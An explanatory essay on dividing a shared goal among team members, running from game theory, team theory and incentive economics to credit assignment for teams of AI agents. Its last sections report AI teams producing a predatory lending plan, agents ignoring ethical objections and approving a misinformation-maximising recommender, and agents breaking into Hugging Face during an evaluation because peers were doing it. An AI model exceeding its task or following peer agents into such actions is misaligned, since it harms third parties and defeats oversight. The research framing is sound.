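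Two agents that moved together would escape, since they would produce 4 units instead of 2, and the others would then gain by joining them. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much joint moves help in covering problems with 20 agents that all pursue G. The guarantee rises from 1/2 when agents move only one at a time to 1 when all 20 can move together. However, larger groups have more combinations of options to check. If each agent has ten options, a group of five has 100,000 combinations.

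### Agents that cannot see one another

All these rules, except those for agents working alone, assume that an agent can count the others on its site, which a broken radio or jammed signal may prevent. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, represent who can observe whom as an information network and let each agent's reward depend only on the agents it can see. They prove that in covering problems, a single missing link lowers the best possible guarantee from 63 per cent to at most 50 per cent, however many agents there are.

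Suppose, for example, that sites A and B are each worth 1, agent 2 can cover only A, and agent 1 can cover either. If agent 1 can't see agent 2, it expects the same reward at both sites, whatever the rule. It may therefore stay on A, for a total of 1 instead of 2.

Even with further failures, marginal contributions still guarantee 1/2 if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. The loss is greater when several agents can see nobody, even if others can see them. With three such agents out of ten, the guarantee falls to 1/4, because all three may choose a site that a fourth agent already covers, leaving three equally valuable sites uncovered. Marginal contribution is the best rule in this case too.

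When agents' efforts reinforce one another, by contrast, the communication network doesn't affect the guarantee, which is low in any case. Giving each agent the full value of its site, regardless of who else is there, does as well as any rule can, so a designer can ignore communication without weakening the guarantee.

Singh and Brown's results cover only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) point out that some networks allow problems with no pure equilibrium. In such problems, agents that take turns improving their rewards may never settle, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

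### Typical cases

A low guarantee means that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show how often that case occurs. Chandan and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets. They compared three ways of setting the vehicles' objectives: equal shares, giving everyone G, and their own rule for diminishing returns. Under each, the vehicles reached the best possible arrangement in at least a quarter of the problems. Giving everyone G produced the worst single result but also the highest median.

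Paccagnan and Marden tested 100,000 similar random problems. The guarantees were 69 per cent for the best rule, 57 per cent for equal shares and 56 per cent for marginal contributions, and the worst results they found were about 15 per cent better than these. In these tests, the best rule did better across most of the range as well as in the worst case. The results probably differ from those of Chandan and colleagues partly because Paccagnan and Marden looked for the worst equilibrium of each problem, while Chandan and colleagues recorded the one that the vehicles reached by taking turns. A group whose members pursue G may have a bad equilibrium but seldom end up in it. The worst equilibrium matters to a designer who fears an adversary, but for routine work the one that agents usually reach matters more.

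Agents may also run out of time before they reach any equilibrium. Konda and colleagues studied agents that start with no sites and choose in turn. After one round, the best possible guarantee for covering problems is 1/2, and no fixed number of further rounds improves it. Gairing's rule does much worse after one round. Suppose the first of ten agents can cover only site A, and each later agent can cover either A or its own site, which is worth slightly less than the agent's reward for joining A. All ten choose A, for a total of 1 when about 2.4 is possible. As the number of agents grows, the ratio after one round falls towards zero. Agents with better alternatives will leave A in later rounds, but in some problems agents need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium.

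But in 100 random problems with 20 agents, Konda and colleagues found only small average differences between giving everyone G, using the best rule for one round, and using the best rule for equilibria. The results hardly changed after the second round.

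## What if members hold private information or have aims of their own?

The members discussed so far pursue the objectives the designer gives them, and the designer usually knows enough to calculate those objectives. In a real organisation, members often know things that nobody else does, and they have aims of their own. Private knowledge causes problems even when everyone wants the same thing.

### One goal, different knowledge

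The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for groups of this kind. Radner defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. Before anyone learns anything, the team chooses a rule for each member that specifies how they will act on each thing they might learn.

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, studies managers who each know only their own stock of a resource. Suppose Amal runs a store of blankets and Petra a store of stoves. A relief kit contains one of each and is worth 1. A blanket or stove kept in the store for local use is worth 0.4, and one sent to the packing centre but left unpaired is worth nothing. Each store holds 50 or 100 items with equal probability, independently of the other. Both managers want the highest total value, but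 they can't contact each other. The table gives the average total value under some of the rules they could follow.

| | Petra sends nothing | Petra sends 50 | Petra sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal sends nothing | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Amal sends 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Amal sends everything | 30 | 60 | 62.5 |

Arrow proved that in problems like this the best rules set the same ceiling for every manager, who sends that amount, or their whole stock if they have less. Here the best ceiling is 50, which gives an average of 70. If the managers knew each other's stocks, both would send an amount equal to the smaller stock and the average would be 72.5, so a telephone line between the stores would raise the average by at most 2.5.

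The managers could also get stuck at 62.5. If Petra always sends everything and Amal has 100 blankets, each of Amal's last 50 has an even chance of being paired with a stove. Each is therefore worth 0.5 at the packing centre, against 0.4 in the store, so Amal sends everything too. Petra reasons in the same way, and half the time 50 of the items they send go to waste. Neither can raise the total by changing their own rule alone, and the same is true if both send nothing.

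*Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) calls a set of rules with this property person-by-person satisfactory. Such a set is a Nash equilibrium among members who all have G as their objective, so it may fall short of the jointly best set unless G is smooth and has diminishing returns in the right sense. The number of kits is not smooth, because it is the smaller of two numbers, with a kink where they are equal. Amal and Petra could avoid settling on an inferior set by agreeing on their rules in advance, or perhaps by each asking what "we" should do, which philosophers call team reasoning.

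Finding the best rules can be very hard. The abstract of *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves every case. It also cites an easy case that Radner found. If all the unknowns follow normal distributions and the costs are quadratic, some set of linear rules is best, so each member can just multiply what they observe by fixed numbers.

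### Actions that carry messages

Radner's result covers members whose actions don't affect what the others see. Witsenhausen (1968) showed in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* that it can fail when one member acts after another, even with only two members. Many people had expected it to hold in that case.

In the usual version, a random number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The first controller sees it exactly and may change it, which adds 0.04 times the square of the change to the team's penalty. The second controller sees the result with added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, and may then subtract any amount from the result without penalty. The square of whatever is left also counts toward the team's penalty.

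If the first controller does nothing, the average cost is about 0.962. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) calculate that the best linear rules reduce it only to 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 4 and every negative number to −4, the moves cost about 0.363 on average. The second controller then only has to tell 4 from −4, which the noise almost never prevents, so the total cost is below 0.3742.

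The first controller's action also sends a message to the second. Similarly, a night operator who can't leave a note might turn a dial to one of two settings that the day shift can tell apart through dirty glass. If the second controller also knew the original number, no message would be needed and the cost would be 0. According to Varaiya, linear rules are again sufficient in such problems if each member knows everything known to the members whose actions affected what that member sees. Witsenhausen expected the difficulty to matter most in practice where widely separated stations control a large system, as in air traffic control.

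Nobody has found a formula for the best rules in the standard case, and there may not be a usable one. Lu and Li (2026) proved in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that linear rules are best whenever the original number's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise. Above that, they are best only if the cost factor for changing the number is high enough. In the standard case, where the standard deviation is 5, the factor would have to be about 3.9 instead of 0.04. Where linear rules are not best, no formula built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms gives the first controller's best rule exactly, though a simple formula may come very close.

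### Paying for honesty

Members who have their own aims may also lie about what they know. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considers a firm whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions based on their managers' reports. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit may send a false report to get more of the resource. Groves proposes paying each manager their division's profit plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to earn, based on all the reports, minus a fixed charge. Even if the head can't tell whether a report is true, the manager can then expect to gain from it only if the firm does.

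The same idea works for a single public decision, where it is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Everyone reports what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the sum is positive. *Incentive-based Decentralization* explains that anyone whose report changes the decision must pay the net amount that the opposite decision would have been worth to the others. Suppose a project is worth 30 to Farah and 20 to Gus, and would cost Hana 40.

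| | Value | Sum for the other two | Decision without this person | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | +30 | −20 | stop | 20 | +10 |
| Gus | +20 | −10 | stop | 10 | +10 |
| Hana | −40 | +50 | go ahead | 0 | −40 |

The values sum to 10, so the project goes ahead. Farah's report can affect whether the project happens, but not the price of 20 she pays if it does. She gains 10 by telling the truth, and a lie could only stop the project and leave her with no gain. Gus is in the same position with a price of 10. Hana could stop the project by claiming a loss of more than 50, but to avoid her loss of 40 she would have to pay the 50 that the others would lose.

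The last column is each person's marginal contribution, which is the best total with that person minus the best total the others could reach alone. For Hana this is 10 − 50 = −40. Nobody compensates her, and a group that wanted to would have to find the money elsewhere. The mechanism also fails if members lie together. If Farah and Gus each report 100, neither report alone changes the decision, so neither person pays anything.

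Hana can gain by exaggerating her loss if the mechanism hands back the 30 it collects in equal thirds, even though handing it back would seem fair. With an honest report she gets back 10. If she claims a loss of 49, the project still goes ahead, but Farah now pays 29 and Gus pays 19, so Hana's third of the total is 16.

No cleverer refund solves the problem in general. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, sets out a result by Green and Laffont for valuations that can vary continuously. If honesty is to be each member's best policy whatever the others report, and the group is always to make the best decision, then each member must receive the others' total value plus an amount that does not depend on that member's own report. (A negative sum is a payment by the member.)

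Suppose that with three members these sums always cancelled out. Each member's value counts towards the sums of the two others, so twice the best total would have to equal a sum of three terms, each of which does not depend on one member's report. We can test this on the eight cases in which Farah's value is 30 or 0, Gus's is 20 or 0, and Hana's is −40 or 0, by adding the best totals for the cases with an even number of zeros and subtracting those for the cases with an odd number. A term that does not depend on one member's report appears once with a plus and once with a minus for each pair of values of the other two, so the result should be 0. But the best totals give 10 + 30 + 20 + 0 − 50 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 10, so the sums can't always cancel out.

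The group can give the money to someone who has no say in the decision. It can also accept a weaker guarantee, that honesty is each member's best choice on average if the others are honest too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the payments can then balance if the members' valuations are statistically independent. Unlike the original mechanism, this one requires the designer to know how likely each valuation is.

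### Effort that nobody can see

Groves remarked that a share of the firm's total profit also gives managers a reason to be honest. In his model any positive share is enough, because managers lose nothing by making the right decision. The size of the share matters when the right decision is to work hard.

Suppose four partners produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs a partner e²/2. Another unit of effort adds 1 to output, so each partner should work until the next unit would cost 1, which happens at e = 1. Output is then 4, the total cost is 2 and the surplus is 2. If the partners share output equally, each chooses e to maximise e/4 − e²/2, which gives e = 1/4. Output falls to 1, the total cost to 0.125 and the surplus to 0.875.

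Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if the partners can observe only total output, no other way of sharing out exactly what the team produces would secure efficient effort either. Suppose that all four partners in the example exert an effort of 1. If one of them cut this to 0.9, that partner would save 0.095 in effort and output would fall from 4 to 3.9. To deter the cut, the partner's share must fall by at least 0.095 when output is 3.9. But any of the four could have caused the drop, so all four shares must fall by that much, or 0.38 in total. Output has fallen by only 0.1, so the other 0.28 has to go to someone outside the team.

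Holmström therefore proposed bringing in an outside party. The partners could agree to take 1 each if output reaches 4, and to give everything to the outsider if it doesn't. Each partner then gains 0.5 by working and loses the whole share by slacking. Maskin describes this as an interpretation of an older argument by Alchian and Demsetz, who tried to explain why firms have owners separate from the people who run them.

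The agreement has its own weaknesses. If the other three partners do nothing, the fourth would have to spend 8 in effort to earn a share of 1, so everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The outsider may also be tempted to secretly pay one partner 1 to slack off slightly, since the outsider could then collect 3.9 and keep 2.9. Eswaran and Kotwal raised the general problem of the outsider's incentives in 1984, and 鵜野 (2024) reviews their argument in *階層組織の失敗*.

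Holmström's impossibility result also depends on its assumptions. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes do without an outsider by using a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. If the member who is spared is chosen by lot and keeps everything, one of four partners who cuts effort from 1 to 0.9 can still expect a quarter of 3.9, or 0.975, and loses only 0.025 on average. That average loss would not deter a partner who cares only about averages, but the 75 per cent chance of getting nothing might well deter one who fears risk.

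Measuring output in more detail is a less harsh solution. *Joint Production in Teams* (a CEPR discussion paper) gives a condition under which a team can almost always divide all of its output among its members and still work efficiently. For four partners who each choose a single level of effort, the condition requires output to have at least two separate dimensions.

### Rewarding what can be measured

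Organisations often reward the part of the goal that they can measure. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted people for their publications. Orphanages existed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget and prestige grew with the number of children housed, which gave directors a reason to make adoption difficult.

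Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general account in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides attention between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Suppose a teacher is happy to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how much of it goes on test practice and how much on encouraging curiosity. The value to the school is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the teacher has no reason to refuse an even split, which is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher spends all eight hours on test practice, which is worth 8 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus might persuade the teacher to work ten hours, but the product would still be 0.

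So a fixed salary can be the best contract even when a good measure of one task is available. Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that it can help to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The case for a fixed salary is weaker for a teacher who would do very little on one, or whose test practice also encourages curiosity.

Field studies have found both good and bad results. Edward Lazear reported in 2000 that productivity at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, rose by 44 per cent when it began paying workers for each windscreen they fitted. About half of the rise came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest from changes in who worked there. The number of windscreens fitted covered most of what the company wanted, and fitters had to fix their own bad work.

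Schools are harder to measure. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 Kenyan primary schools, in half of which teachers could win prizes worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary for good exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Jacob and Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators in Chicago cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year.

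But Muralidharan and Sundararaman reported in 2011 that, in a trial in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, teacher bonuses of about 3 per cent of annual pay raised scores after two years by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which there was no bonus. The size of the risk in the multitask model therefore depends on how closely the unrewarded work is tied to the rewarded work.

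### Norms, identity and repeated dealings

If people cared only about pay and effort, large firms would gain almost nothing from a collective bonus. In 1995 Continental Airlines promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month the airline ranked among the most punctual. One baggage handler could hardly affect the ranking, yet Knez and Simester found that punctuality improved, and that it improved more at airports where Continental's own staff did the work than at those where it used contractors, who were not eligible for the bonus. They attributed the result partly to employees working in small groups and monitoring one another.

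George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue that people who identify with an organisation also think less of themselves when they let it down. Suppose each partner in the partnership of four minds each unit by which their own effort falls below 1 as much as losing 0.75 in money. Equal shares are then enough to secure full effort, because a quarter of the incentive comes from the share and the rest from conscience.

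Payments can also weaken a norm. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. A designer who sets incentives on the assumption that people have no conscience may therefore get less effort than before.

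Partners who expect to keep working together have another reason not to slack, and it doesn't depend on an outsider. Suppose the four share output equally every month and agree to all return to efforts of 1/4 for good if output ever falls below 4. Full effort earns each partner 0.5 a month. A partner who cuts effort to 1/4 gets about 0.78 in that month but only about 0.22 in every later one. The immediate gain and the later monthly loss are both 0.28, so a partner gains nothing overall by slacking as long as a unit next month is worth at least half as much to the partners as a unit now.

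This works because any drop in output proves that someone slacked. Maskin gives an example in which luck matters too. Two workers produce either 12 units or nothing, and the effort is as bad for each of them as losing 3 units. The chance of success is 2/3 if both work, 1/3 if one does and 0 if neither does. Slacking reduces the chance by 1/3, so each worker must get at least 9 units more after a success than after a failure. Together they would need 18 more, but a success produces only 12. Repetition does not restore efficiency here, because a failure doesn't show which worker slacked, and the pair can't penalize one without rewarding the other.

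The problem disappears if output indicates who slacked. In Maskin's second version, output can be 12, 8 or 0. It is never 8 if only worker 1 slacks, and never 12 if only worker 2 slacks. The pair can then give all the output to worker 1 when it is 8 and to worker 2 when it is 12. Both will work, and no output is wasted.

Hidden effort and private knowledge often occur together. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) takes an example from professional cycling, where riders know far more about their own form on a given day than their teammates do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had worked for a leader who was unwell on a day when Cavendish was strong. Riders may work hard for whichever leader the team has chosen because they have future races in mind, but a leader who admits to feeling weak loses their help for the day.

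## How is a team's goal divided among AI agents, and what is lost in the division?

Holmström's partnership problem also arises among AI agents, even though a designer can choose what to train them for, since they have no wages to bargain over and no reason to save effort. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score. Suppose one agent plans a piece of software, a second writes it, and a third tests it. The tester reports a serious bug, the coder ignores the report, and the software fails. If all three receive a score of 0, training discourages the tester's good report as much as the coder's mistake. The designer therefore has to work out how much each member, or each action, contributed to the shared result, which is called the credit assignment problem.

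### Critics and sums

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, trains a second program, called a critic, to predict the team's score from the situation and every agent's actions. An agent's credit is the critic's prediction for what the team did, minus the average prediction over all the actions that agent could have taken with the other agents' actions unchanged. The average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it.

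Suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2, and the critic predicts team scores of 10, 6 and 1. The weighted average is 5 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 7, so the robot gets a credit of 3 for going left, −1 for going right and −6 for waiting. This credit is a marginal contribution with an average action as the baseline. It depends on good predictions for actions the robot did not take, and the trained models in Moghaddasi's simulated forest fire made errors in those predictions.

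Two other methods from 2018, VDN (value-decomposition networks) and QMIX, divide the prediction itself. Each agent learns a score Qᵢ for its own actions, based only on what it can see, and the agents' scores combine into a prediction Q of the team's score. After training, each agent just picks the action it scores highest. For this to work, the agents' separate best actions must together form the team's best joint action:

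best joint action under Q = (best action under Q₁, …, best action under Qₙ)

VDN guarantees this by making Q the sum of the Qᵢ. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's score never lowers the team's.

Neither can represent every task. Suppose two robots can each lift one end of a beam or wait, and the beam breaks if only one lifts.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
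| Robot 1 lifts | 10 | −20 |
| Robot 1 waits | −20 | 0 |

If the team's value is a sum of one value per robot, lifting must add the same amount whatever the other robot does. In this example, lifting adds 30 if the other robot also lifts and subtracts 20 if the other robot waits. The best-fitting sum uses the average of 30 and −20, weighted by how often the other robot lifts or waits. If both robots lift in half of their trials, the average is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so both learn to lift. If both lift in only 30 per cent of their trials, the average is 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −5, so both learn to wait.

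QMIX can't represent this table either, because it doesn't allow lifting to be better in one column and worse in the other. Unlike a sum, it can represent a milder version in which a lone lifter only wastes its time, so that the table has one 10 and three 0s.

Researchers tested COMA and QMIX on battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each unit repeatedly chooses from the same short list of moves. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that a language model agent, by contrast, may never produce the same message twice.

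### Rewards for teams of language models

The simplest way to divide a team's goal among language models is to give every agent the team's score. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists free-riding as this method's main weakness, because an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same reward as the rest.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* studies pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. In some pairings the Solver did better alone, yet a shared reward encourages the Thinker whenever the answer is right. The paper proposes having the Solver also answer without the Thinker's reasoning, and crediting the Thinker with the difference between the two results. The Solver's reward combines the team and solo results, because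 removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, the change ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse, where 12.5 points is five problems. The method also needed more runs than the shared reward, which makes the small gains on MATH500 less impressive.

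Measuring each agent's credit by removing it and seeing how the result changes can miss overlapping contributions. If two search agents find the same crucial fact, each gets a credit of 0 because the other still supplies it. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Yang and colleagues propose using it for successful runs. A judge program would then divide each agent's share among its messages. For failed runs, they would locate the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. They have not tested the scheme. An exact Shapley value also requires a result for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

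*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that needs less computation, in which a planner divides a question among workers that search the web or run code. Although its name refers to Shapley, SHARP removes one worker at a time and compares the results, so it also misses overlapping contributions. Each worker's reward combines the team's result, the worker's own marginal contribution and a small bonus for using its tools correctly. Part of the planner's reward is based on the average of its workers' positive contributions.

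Teams trained with SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent across four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 per cent for the best rival team and 27.89 per cent for a single agent with ordinary training. The paper's headline gain of 14 per cent over other teams compares SHARP with an average that includes an untrained team. Computing the contributions nearly doubled the training time per batch, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 per cent less text per question.

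Even after this training, only 13 per cent of the calls to workers improved the result, while 4.4 per cent made it worse and the rest made no difference. In one of the calls counted as harmful, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team's answer was marked wrong. Without the worker, the team answered "Democratic-Republican", which was marked right. Better credit assignment can't correct a mistaken score, and here it would train the worker to leave out a correct fact.

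### Running the alternative

A critic has to predict what would have happened if an agent had written something else, but a team that works only in text can often run the alternative. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called C3, which returns to a saved point in the team's transcript, replaces one message, and has the later agents finish the job again. C3 tries several alternative messages at each point, runs each one to the end several times, and credits each message with its average score minus the average for the others. If four alternatives average 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the first gets a credit of 0.75 minus 0.42, or about 0.33.

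With four continuations for each alternative, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on 16. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Two of the careful rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with a shared team reward. C3 also used 37 per cent fewer training tokens (the units of text that models process) than a method with a critic, because it regenerates only what comes after the changed message.

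Chen and colleagues also explain that deleting an agent's message measures something different from replacing it. After a deletion, the later agents read a transcript with a gap, and their reaction to the gap affects the score. This shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but comparisons between different agents can be misleading.

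The noise in C3's estimates depends on how many runs each decision gets, not directly on the number of agents. But a fixed budget of eight runs per problem, split among five decisions, gives each fewer than two on average, so some messages would have no alternative to compare with.

C3 gives unbiased credit only if the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the system draws any missing random element afresh. An agent that has changed a file, sent an order or visited a web page may have altered something that restoring the text doesn't undo. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), proves that a record of text, actions and results may then not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool A half the time and tool B the other half, depending on something the transcript omits, and always succeeds. Tool A might have worked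 every time and B only when the agent chose it, or the reverse might be true. The transcripts would be identical in both cases.

### Division by instruction

All these methods divide a score after the work is finished. In many teams of AI agents, an agent called an orchestrator also divides the work beforehand, breaking a task into sub-tasks and handing them to other agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported that its Kimi K2.5 system could direct up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 up to 300.

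An orchestrator needs its own training. According to Zhang's survey of agent teams, Moonshot rewarded K2.5 for the result of the task, with bonuses for running work in parallel and for sub-agents finishing their work. The bonus for finished work discouraged the orchestrator from starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which could otherwise earn it the bonus for parallel work. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end it rewarded only the result.

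The orchestrator's instructions then become the sub-agents' individual goals, and anything the instructions leave out may be missing from the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly used. In the paper, alignment means that Claude follows the principles Anthropic publishes and trains it on, which is narrower than the usual meaning, that an AI system acts as people intend.

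Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy of managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against wrongdoing, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The other two tasks went to an AI software team, in which a project manager assigned work to coding agents that approved one another's changes. One task was to produce a news recommender that attracted many views while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent. The other was to produce a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that kept down both costs and missed cases.

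For comparison, a single agent running the same model did each task. In the consultancy tasks, it received the list of roles and instructions to imagine the discussion among them. A panel of AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, and tests on new data determined the software's scores. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude Opus, where scores range from 0 to 1.

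| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent in all three settings. One request came from a bank that made its largest profits from poorer and minority customers who kept extending their loans. In one run, the single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. This proposal scored 5.5 for business and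 2.5 for ethics.

Single agents refused more often, and refusals receive top marks for ethics, but this explains only part of the difference. About 78 per cent of the ethics gap in the consultancy remained when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored the single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for the organisations across 74 proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters could not be measured.

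### How the constraints disappeared

Shen and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the division of labor was one cause. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering them. A single agent, which saw the whole request, always discussed the ethics.

Another cause was that objections had no effect. Agents that were focused on their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, one agent devised an article-ranking method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal anyway. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests.

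In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another agent's code ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent in the matching run. This looks more like a bug than a choice of profit over truth. It still supports the point about division, because an agent that wrote both parts would have been more likely to notice the contradiction. But it also means the ethics scores partly measure poor coordination.

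The researchers tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies and contact lists, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini often did worse than a single agent even on business, partly because the agents failed to format their emails correctly.

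### Organisations that check themselves

Human institutions divide work partly to make it more reliable, as when one employee approves payments and another audits them. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that AI teams should do the same instead of relying on every agent to be trustworthy. In his document-writing system, a Composer drafts a text from source material, a Corroborator checks each claim against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without access to the sources. A draft that fails either check goes back to the Composer.

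Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 per cent of the drafts it checked as containing fabrication. Successful projects took 4.3 rounds on average, and their quality scores rose by 79 per cent from the first draft to the accepted one. When the system received a task it could do only by inventing material, it first tried to do so, but over five rounds it shifted to refusing and suggesting alternatives, although no agent had been told to refuse.

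This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the system revises drafts until the Critic's score passes a threshold, so accepted drafts are bound to score higher than rejected ones. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, and describes the results as observations, not a controlled experiment. The results do show that agents assigned to check work can catch many errors made by another agent from the same model family.

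The two studies are compatible, because the same agents can form a fragile team or a robust one. Suppose each agent respects a constraint 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If ten agents write parts of a report and a single lapse spoils it, about 60 per cent of reports will be clean. Now add two checkers who each read the whole report and catch 70 per cent of lapses. If either can send the report back, 9 per cent of the spoiled reports will get through, or fewer than 4 per cent of all reports. If the other agents can ignore the checkers, as they could in the consultancy, the checkers add nothing. The independence assumption is optimistic, since copies of one model probably share many blind spots.

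### Does alignment compose?

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a team of aligned agents need not be aligned as a team. Großmann (2026) extends this point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, arguing that if a group needs its own test of alignment, its members' alignment does not guarantee the group's, and that the same problem will recur when the group deals with people and institutions.

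Agents can lead one another away from their assigned task. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

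An agent that reasons like this was hardly well aligned to begin with, and the same objection applies to the experiments. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Perhaps teamwork only exposes faults that the members already had. In the consultancy, single copies of Opus 4.1 that agreed to write the proposal averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics, so they may have had such faults. The newer model, Opus 4.5, also nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, as one would expect if better members make better teams. In the news task, however, single agents and teams improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap remained.

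Even perfect alignment of the members doesn't guarantee a good result for the team, and this claim doesn't depend on the experiments. Amal and Petra, the managers of the blanket and stove stores, both want exactly what their organisation wants, and they can still get stuck with rules that waste supplies. Perfect agents can also cause harm together when none of them sees enough. Glukhov and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, showed that individually safe answers can together reveal harmful information, and an agent that sees only one of the questions has no reason to refuse it. The experiments add evidence about how much today's teams lose. The objection is partly right about that loss, because much of it seems to come from faults in particular models and from badly designed teams.

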